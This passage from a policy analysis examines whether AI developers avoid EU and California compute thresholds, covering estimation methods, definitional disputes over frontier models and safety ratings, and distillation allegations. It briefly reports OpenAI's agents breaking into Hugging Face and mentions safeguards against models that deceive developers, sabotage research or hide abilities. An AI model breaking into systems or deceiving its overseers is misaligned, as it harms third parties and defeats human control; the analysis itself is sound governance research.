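More models lie near the European threshold, but Epoch AI's list starts at that threshold, 10^25, so it leaves out any models below it. Nine models are between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25, and six of those are at 1.2 × 10^25 or lower. These models cluster just above the threshold, whereas avoidance would put them just below it.

Epoch AI also knows of 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25, though it can't confidently rule out that they are above it. If all 22 were between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, the count would be 22 below and 9 above. If models were equally likely to fall on either side, a result that lopsided would occur only 1.5% of the time. If nine of the 22 were in that range and the others were smaller, the count would be nine on each side. Whether training runs cluster just below the threshold therefore depends on where the 22 lie,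 and Epoch AI has no estimate for some of them.

Comparing only the better-documented models helps a little. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B took 6.3 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI describes Yi Lightning, a Chinese language model, and Meta's Movie Gen, a video model, as slightly below 10^25. Inflection-2, GLM-4, Pangu Ultra and Nemotron-4 340B have estimates between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI labels high-precision. These eight models, four on each side of 10^25, show no sign of bunching. All of them came out before the European duties took effect in August 2025, so they can't show how developers respond to duties in force. At most, their developers could have been anticipating the AI Act, which, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the EU adopted in June 2024.

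The 10^25 FLOP threshold is a round number, and people who plan large projects like round numbers. Before any law attached duties to that figure, Inflection AI announced that it had trained Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP. If other developers aim for powers of ten, models will cluster around the legal thresholds for reasons unrelated to the law. A few would land slightly under, which could be mistaken for avoidance. To check for this, researchers could look for a similar cluster at 10^24, where neither the EU nor any American state sets a threshold for general-purpose models.

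A single judgement can move a model across a threshold, as happened with Inflection-2.5, the next version. Its developer said that it took 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, or 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 because the new model outperformed Inflection-2 and had presumably used at least as much compute. That is a sensible guess, but the same evidence would fit a developer that had deliberately trained a better model with less compute.

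### How estimation errors hide a cluster

Epoch AI checked its benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. That range is wider than the bands on either side of the threshold.

Suppose that twelve developers all avoided the American threshold by stopping at exactly 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a more blatant cluster than anything in the French data. Suppose also that outsiders estimated each total with errors of this size, equally likely to be too high or too low. On average, the estimates would come out like this:

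| Estimated compute | Expected number of the twelve models |
|---|---|
| Below 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 3.2 |
| 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 | 3.0 |
| Above 2 × 10^26 | 2.5 |

Nobody looking at these estimates would suspect anything.

The errors are also systematic, whereas this example treats them as random. The benchmark method estimates how much compute a model's ability would normally require. When a developer achieves the same ability with less compute, the method overestimates the compute used, possibly placing the model above the threshold that the developer avoided. In Epoch AI's own check, the method estimated 2.0 × 10^25 for Llama 3 70B and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen2.5-72B, although both had taken less than the European threshold of 10^25.

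The estimate for GPT-4.5 may have the opposite error. The figure of 6.4 × 10^25 comes from benchmark scores, which were low for a model with such heavy pre-training, so it could easily be too low. In explaining its figure for Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model of comparable scale. If GPT-4.5 was really above 10^26, the count near the American threshold changes from four below and one above to three below and two above. If it was far enough above to fall outside the window, the count is three below and one above.

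Estimates based on hardware avoid this problem but need assumptions of their own. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pre-train its Claude Opus 4 series. After Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26, he revised his guess in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. He halved the number of chips and assumed that Anthropic had used 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 16-bit operations about half as fast as 8-bit ones, so the two changes together bring the total down to roughly 7.5 × 10^25. His estimate thus fell from three times the American threshold to below it because of one sentence from the company.

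The labels on these estimates can be inconsistent. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro as high-precision in its list but speculative in its database. The calculation uses a parameter count from Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors.

### What secrecy removes from the sample

AI companies usually keep their compute totals secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes. Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable models it counted in 2023 that were based on a new training run. Its database also misses models that developers never announce. It takes time to add new models, so Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their analysis.

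Only two of the sixteen models in the table, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-6 Astra, came out while one of today's thresholds was in force, so the table has little of the most relevant evidence. If the reported figures are right, gpt-oss-120b is well below 10^26 and GPT-6 Astra is well above it. They are therefore weak evidence of how developers behave near 10^26 under California's law.

Companies also choose what to reveal. After Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that it "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to Willison (2025). This puts the model below the threshold but does not show how far below, which is the information a bunching test requires. If companies are more willing to announce that a model is below a threshold than that one is above it, a collection of such statements would give the appearance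 of bunching even if there were none.

Developers also had business reasons to train fewer models above the thresholds. In late 2024, Understanding AI cited reports from Bloomberg and The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies then put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. It adds that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any other model but was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Poor returns could explain a scarcity of models above 10^26 as well as fear of regulation could. Only a matching excess of models just below the threshold would be evidence that developers were avoiding regulation.

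The public data is still good enough to establish that xAI did not hold Grok 3 or Grok 4 below 10^26, and that the open-weight models with published details do not cluster just below that threshold. It can't exclude modest avoidance by developers that keep their compute totals secret, and it can't detect avoidance of California's threshold, since almost no public totals exist for models released in 2026. An absence of visible clustering is therefore weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding the thresholds.

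### Disclosure that would settle the question

A decisive test would need compute totals for training runs on both sides of each threshold. Current laws mostly collect information from developers above the thresholds, so a developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^25 operations files nothing in California. Regulators could fix this by requiring a one-line report of total compute from any developer whose run exceeds, for example, a third of the threshold. Some developers might then stay below a third, but they would have very little reason to avoid a one-line report.

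Those reports would have to count compute in the same way. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for doing so. For a bunching test, developers would need to list the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately. Two significant figures would be enough to distinguish 9.5 × 10^25 from 7 × 10^25, but totals rounded to the nearest factor of two would be too coarse for the test.

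Companies would object to publishing exact training totals, but a regulator could collect them in confidence and publish only how many models fell into each band. Companies have begun to share some internal figures. OpenAI published pre-training losses, and Kaplan (2026) later did the same in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Someone would also have to check the totals. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor measurements that include how it allocates compute. With that access, evaluators could confirm a training total from the company's own records instead of guessing it from benchmark scores.

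Even with accurate totals, a dozen models would usually be too few to reveal modest avoidance. Regulators could address this by asking for the planned total before a run starts as well as the final one. Suppose a developer tells the regulator that it plans to use 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, then finishes at 9.6 × 10^25. The regulator can ask what changed, and the developer may have a good answer, such as a training method that worked better than expected. If it doesn't, that single case would be stronger evidence of arbitrage than any count of finished models.

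## How leading developers have applied the definitions to their own models

A developer can try to avoid a duty without shrinking its training run by arguing that the definition doesn't cover its model. For example, it might leave some of the compute out of the total or decide that the finished model isn't a "frontier" model. Because the developer gives up no capability, avoiding even the small burden of publishing and reporting might be reason enough to try. It risks a penalty if the argument fails, and criticism if the public hears about it.

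### Which operations count

The state laws count both the original training run and the developer's later training of its own model, but developers must work out for themselves whether several other uses of compute belong in the total. Suppose a developer builds one model with the compute listed below. During reinforcement learning, separate reward models score the new model's practice answers. The developer also uses a larger model of its own, the teacher, to generate some of the training data.

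| Use of compute | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the parameters | 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating the practice answers | 1.8 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Reward models | 0.3 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| A stretch of pre-training that failed and had to be repeated | 0.8 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^25 |
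| Generating the synthetic data | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Training the teacher | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.58 × 10^26 |

The model is the same in every row, but it becomes a frontier model in California only if the developer counts the synthetic data. The developer is covered either way because it trained the teacher above 10^26 FLOP, so it needs a safety framework if its revenue is also above $500 million. The count determines whether the new model needs its own transparency report and whether the developer must report a serious incident involving it to the state.

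Developers can also disagree about how to measure a single row. One might count the operations the training run performed, while another multiplies its number of chips by the hours they ran and their rated speed. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 41% of their rated speed, as Nvidia's did with Nemotron-4 340B, the second method gives about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the final pre-training run alone. A developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the first method, which gives a lower figure and is also more accurate.

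Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that ambiguities like these create loopholes. Their seven principles are meant to reduce gaming of the total, avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and produce consistent results across companies and jurisdictions. They also point out that the only earlier public guidelines came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. Those companies are also the closest to the thresholds.

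It is hard to prevent gaming without discouraging safety work. Suppose the developer in the table stops counting at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and then wants to spend another 2 × 10^24 training the model to refuse requests about weapons. If that training counts, the model crosses the threshold, so the developer has a reason to skip it. If safety training is exempt, the developer has a reason to label as much of its reinforcement learning as possible "safety training". An outsider would find it hard to tell the two apart, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

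These choices mattered less when legislators first chose compute as a measure. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of total compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so everything else added 1% to 11% to the pre-training figure. In the example, everything else adds 80% to that figure, even without counting the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute accepts compute as a useful proxy for now and suggests that it could be one of several triggers for testing what a model can do.

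No leading developer has publicly relied on a narrow count to avoid a duty. This is weak evidence of restraint, because none publishes a breakdown like the one in the table.

### Who decides what "frontier" means

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although it said the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson said it would not get one because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

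When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policies, the company pointed to its Preparedness Framework and a 2023 blog post. The framework, a voluntary safety policy, concentrates on releases that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. In the blog post, OpenAI promised to focus safety testing on models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

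Under that second test, a company could repeatedly match the best model on the market without ever having a frontier model. California's current definition doesn't depend on how a model compares with its competitors. GPT-4.1 would be a frontier model there if it took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but not if it took 5 × 10^25, whatever OpenAI called it. OpenAI hasn't published the figure.

OpenAI had a reasonable case on catastrophic risk alone. In the same month, it published a system card for o3, a more capable model, and concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement, so GPT-4.1 very probably didn't either. But a system card also covers ordinary failures, such as users tricking a model into breaking its rules, and these matter most in a model that many businesses use. Security researchers had raised concerns about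 GPT-4.1, and one critic told CyberScoop that OpenAI should have expected businesses to adopt it widely.

No American law set a threshold for frontier models in April 2025, so the episode did not involve evading the law. It does show that a leading developer, when free to define "frontier" itself, chose a definition that excluded its own new product.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, so it could hardly claim that the model was behind the frontier. But it released the model without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

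A six-page card followed in April. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". The delay stems from how Google labels its releases. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the company publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

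The longer report appeared in late June, and two months later British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body (Fortune, 2025). The three-month wait for the longer report was about half of the 26 weeks that the earlier calculation assumed as a model's useful life. The "experimental" label therefore didn't exempt Gemini 2.5 Pro from disclosure, but it delayed the fuller report for much of the period when the information would have been most useful.

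Those promises were voluntary. A company that did the same now with a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to persuade a state regulator that offering an experimental version to the public was not a release. In Illinois, for example, the transparency report is due before release. If regulators accepted the argument, labeling a model "experimental" would become an easy form of arbitrage, because the developer would not have to reduce compute or give up customers.

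### A high rating and a narrow promise

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, provides evidence on both sides. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, but the company's reasoning shows how much discretion a developer has when it applies its own capability thresholds.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations. OpenAI used three tests to judge this. Hacking contests require the model to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, CVE-Bench measures how consistently it can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, and Cyber Range requires it to attack simulated networks in several steps. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

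GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the hacking contests, and only slightly better on CVE-Bench (90% against 87%). The clear difference was on Cyber Range, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. In its tests, the new model did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%), and it failed every challenge in a harder set of multi-stage attacks.

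A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have found a reason there. OpenAI instead conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, and applied the rating because it couldn't rule that out. The rating had a commercial cost. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and limited the riskiest uses to vetted security professionals.

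OpenAI had done something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. It was the company's first release rated High for biology, again as a precaution, and later models in the GPT-5 family have had the same safeguards. The record also does not suggest that OpenAI held its models just short of the cyber threshold. In November 2025 it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but predicted that its models would cross the threshold in the near future, and they did within three months.

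The dispute was over what a High rating requires inside the company. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Because SB 53 makes a company's published framework binding, the group said this broke California law (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

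OpenAI had anticipated this point in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

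OpenAI's interpretation is sensible as policy, since a model that loses track of a task after a few hours is less likely to carry out a long act of sabotage. But OpenAI published the interpretation just when it needed one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear and accused OpenAI of calling it ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan.

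The factual claim is also doubtful. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, yet in the same system card it credited the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy" on Cyber Range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, saw it produce new results after tens of hours of work. None of this establishes that the model had crossed a threshold for autonomy, but OpenAI had not set one. The company monitored its staff's use of the model, though it conceded that checking activity after the fact would not meet the standard for protecting against these risks.

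OpenAI openly crossed the threshold and argued that doing so required less than the Midas Project thought. It could easily have avoided the alleged breach by changing the text first, as California allows, which is why Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called it "especially embarrassing". The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### What a "Critical" rating cost

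The argument about autonomy resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Johnston told Nolan, for a 25 July Fortune article, that a model able to do this plainly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

He and other critics also thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. The company did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models qualified. Johnston admitted that OpenAI could argue they did not, since the text refers to flaws "of all severity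 levels" and the agents might not have needed the most serious kind.

In September, OpenAI rated its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity. This is the best evidence that leading developers don't always read definitions in their own favour. The risk had already caused delays. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI had slowed work on Astra, and that its largest planned run of one type of training was still on hold while smaller runs continued. Such delays give a leading developer a real motive to stay below a threshold, but OpenAI accepted them.

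Developers can have motives besides caution for giving a model a severe rating. A "Critical" rating is also a sign to customers that the model is extremely good at something, and security firms will pay for that. When OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) doubted that preventing a catastrophe was its only purpose. The promised halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, so OpenAI decides how long the delay lasts.

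A second complaint concerned the document the rating came from, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. According to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune, the framework commits OpenAI to assigning every new model a tier from one to three in each category. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

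OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework instead. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no separate rating for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face break-in had highlighted. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements.

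When it introduced the newer framework, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". If a court agreed that only the newer document binds the company under SB 53, the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model would be voluntary, and OpenAI would risk only its reputation by breaking it. In February, the Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. No regulator or court has decided between the two readings.

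### Changing a rule openly

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes predefined thresholds as an essential part of every safety framework, but each company sets its own and can replace any it finds inconvenient. OpenAI released o3 under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which it had issued the same month.

Anthropic's change was larger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matched specific abilities with specific safety measures, and the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would not pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

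Rewriting a rule is more transparent than avoiding it by mislabelling a model, because the company publishes the new text and anyone can compare it with the old one. Anthropic was open about its change, and critics could hold it to the new wording. But rewriting can remove more protection, since deleting a duty exempts every later model rather than just one. Anthropic's later decision to postpone pre-training its next flagship by six weeks was therefore voluntary, though the old pledge might not have required the delay either.

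The timing of a rewrite can help distinguish arbitrage from a sincere revision. If a company weakens a threshold just before it releases a model that would have crossed it, the amendment has the same effect as arbitrage. If it makes the change well before any such model exists, it has probably changed its mind about the policy. Anthropic's case is hard to classify this way because its pledge depended on an overall judgement about safeguards and the reported reason for the change was competition.

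SB 53 may encourage weaker promises. A developer that breaks a published commitment can be penalized up to $1 million, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise only what it is certain to do. The law had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic's new policy took effect. There is no evidence that this incentive drove Anthropic's decision, but it applies to every developer the law covers. A compute threshold doesn't have this weakness because companies don't write it.

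Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a way to make capability thresholds less arbitrary. A company would state how much risk it will accept, for example that a model must not increase the chance of a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit, and set its capability thresholds there. This would make it harder for the company to move a threshold without explaining why the ability had become less dangerous or why it now accepted more risk.

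They concede that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and that a firm limit might tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without dictating them, and they consider regulators, not companies, the most legitimate authorities to set those limits.

California chose to let companies design their own practices and to check what they report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. As it puts the law into effect, the state still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover.

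The state's first big case against a leading developer doesn't rely on these definitions. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). To win, he doesn't have to show that any model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train or that OpenAI misread its framework, though he does allege that its statements about safety misled the public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

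Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so he would need to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. He also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more. No court has ruled on the claims. If they succeed, a developer that keeps a model outside the definition of a frontier model could still be sued over what the model does.

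## What smaller developers and derivative builders did between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have to defend their readings of the thresholds to regulators, customers and journalists in their own country. Most of the mid-tier developers discussed in this section are Chinese, let anyone download their models, and have more to fear from American export controls than from a $1 million fine in California. Where their models' compute can be estimated, it is far below 10^26 FLOP. Shortages of chips and money explain this better than a wish to avoid legal duties.

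### How much compute the mid-tier models took

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 were each trained with about a third of the compute set by the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. V3 came out in December 2024, when Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above that threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 further to make R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, so R1's total compute includes V3's.

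The European and Californian thresholds both applied by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 and the phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The models' sizes allow a rough estimate of their training compute. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian-language news report, K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open language model. K2 had about 1 trillion. If Moonshot kept K2's design and trained K3 on the same amount of text, pre-training took 2.8 times as much compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If it also increased the text in proportion to the model's size, pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

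MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each request, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026). The formula FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens counts only these active parameters, so pre-training on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 30 trillion would take 7.6 × 10^24. ClawBeat also reports that Xiaomi completed training in under six days for $2.62 million, though that figure seems to cover only reinforcement learning. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $2.62 million would buy another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

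| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 | Thresholds in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24, pre-training only | Below | Below | US 10^26 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24, pre-training only | Below | Below | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25, rough estimate of pre-training | Unclear | Below | EU 10^25, California 10^26 |
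| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, rough estimate including reinforcement learning | Unclear | Below | EU 10^25, California 10^26 |

The two estimates for 2026 rest on assumptions about design and data that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, K3 probably crossed the European threshold, because reinforcement learning on Xiaomi's scale would raise the lower estimate to 1.2 × 10^25. Moonshot also advertised the model's size, which a company trying to escape European attention would not have done, because the European Commission can use the number of parameters as a criterion for designating a model that falls below the threshold.

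Xiaomi had a clearer motive to stay below 10^25. It released MiMo-V2.6 under the permissive MIT licence, according to Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026), so it could lose Europe's open-source exemption by crossing that threshold. The range of compute estimates for MiMo includes values above and below 10^25, so we can't tell from it whether Xiaomi took the threshold into account. The American threshold is too far away to have influenced the run, because although Xiaomi easily passes California's revenue test, it would have needed about nine times as much compute to become a large frontier developer.

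Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu, a Chinese developer that trades as Z.ai abroad, trained GLM-4 with more than 10^25 FLOP before the European duties began. If Zhipu's 2026 model, GLM-5.3, turned out to have taken less than that, either the law or better training methods could explain the reduction.

### Notifications and safety frameworks

V3 and K2 were too small, and came out too early, to require a notification to the European AI Office. Moonshot would have had to notify the office about K3 if it offered K3 in Europe and the model's total training compute passed 10^25 FLOP. Providers don't have to make these notifications public, so a company's silence doesn't show that it broke the rule.

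A missing safety framework is also only weak evidence of evasion. The American states require frameworks only from large frontier developers, so building any of the four models in the table would not require a developer to write one. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 and note that most risk management initiatives are still voluntary.

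### The allegations of copying

The best-documented complaint about mid-tier developers in 2026 is that they trained their models on answers taken from stronger American ones. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

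The US government then took up the complaint. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cyber defence agency named six Chinese firms and called distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives new exchange counts for five of them.

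The table below gives daily averages because the periods differ so much in length. The last column estimates the compute Claude would have used to write the answers, assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange and 10^12 FLOP per token, the figure given earlier for a model trained on 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Compute used to write the answers |
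|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | 2 × 10^21 FLOP |

These counts overstate the amount of training data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers the replies. Moonshot also kept at least some of its exchanges for training.

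The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not responded when the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported an earlier accusation in Chen and Zhang's (2026) *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

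China's government has answered more fully. Its Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in general, but objects to doing it covertly and without permission.

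### How strong the evidence of copying is

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts or how it linked the accounts to companies. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, supports controls on chip exports to China, and was preparing to go public when the September report came out. But OpenAI has made similar accusations from its own records. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. OpenAI linked related activity to more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people connected with Moonshot, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

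The accusation about K3 itself is weaker. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted this because the two launches were so close together. The June export controls had also kept Fable offline for part of the time between them. Anthropic's September report says the vast majority of requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus, an older line of models. It describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up.

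Some public evidence came from K3's own answers. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis showing that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. A model can pick up this habit from text that other people have copied from Claude and posted online, so the analysis doesn't establish a deliberate campaign. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

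Together, the accusations make it likely that several of these developers trained partly on American models' answers, but they don't show how much of any one model's ability came from doing so. Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model gained substantially from fewer exchanges than these companies allegedly collected, and that it could help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the exchanges hardly mentioned them. Anthropic gives no figures for either finding. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios had argued in an April memo that abilities gained this way might not last.

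### Why copying is not threshold arbitrage

The last column of the table shows how much distillation adds to a developer's legal compute total. European rules count the compute used to generate private training data, so Alibaba's total would rise by about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP if it had trained on every exchange, which is less than a tenth of the European threshold. A developer can therefore acquire much of a stronger model's ability while adding little to its total, which is the main fear behind the second view.

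The allegations don't suggest that the purpose was to stay under a compute threshold. The American agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. At that time the executive order set the only threshold in force for general-purpose models, and DeepSeek was using a thirtieth of it. The agencies explain the campaigns by saying that distillation makes development faster and cheaper.

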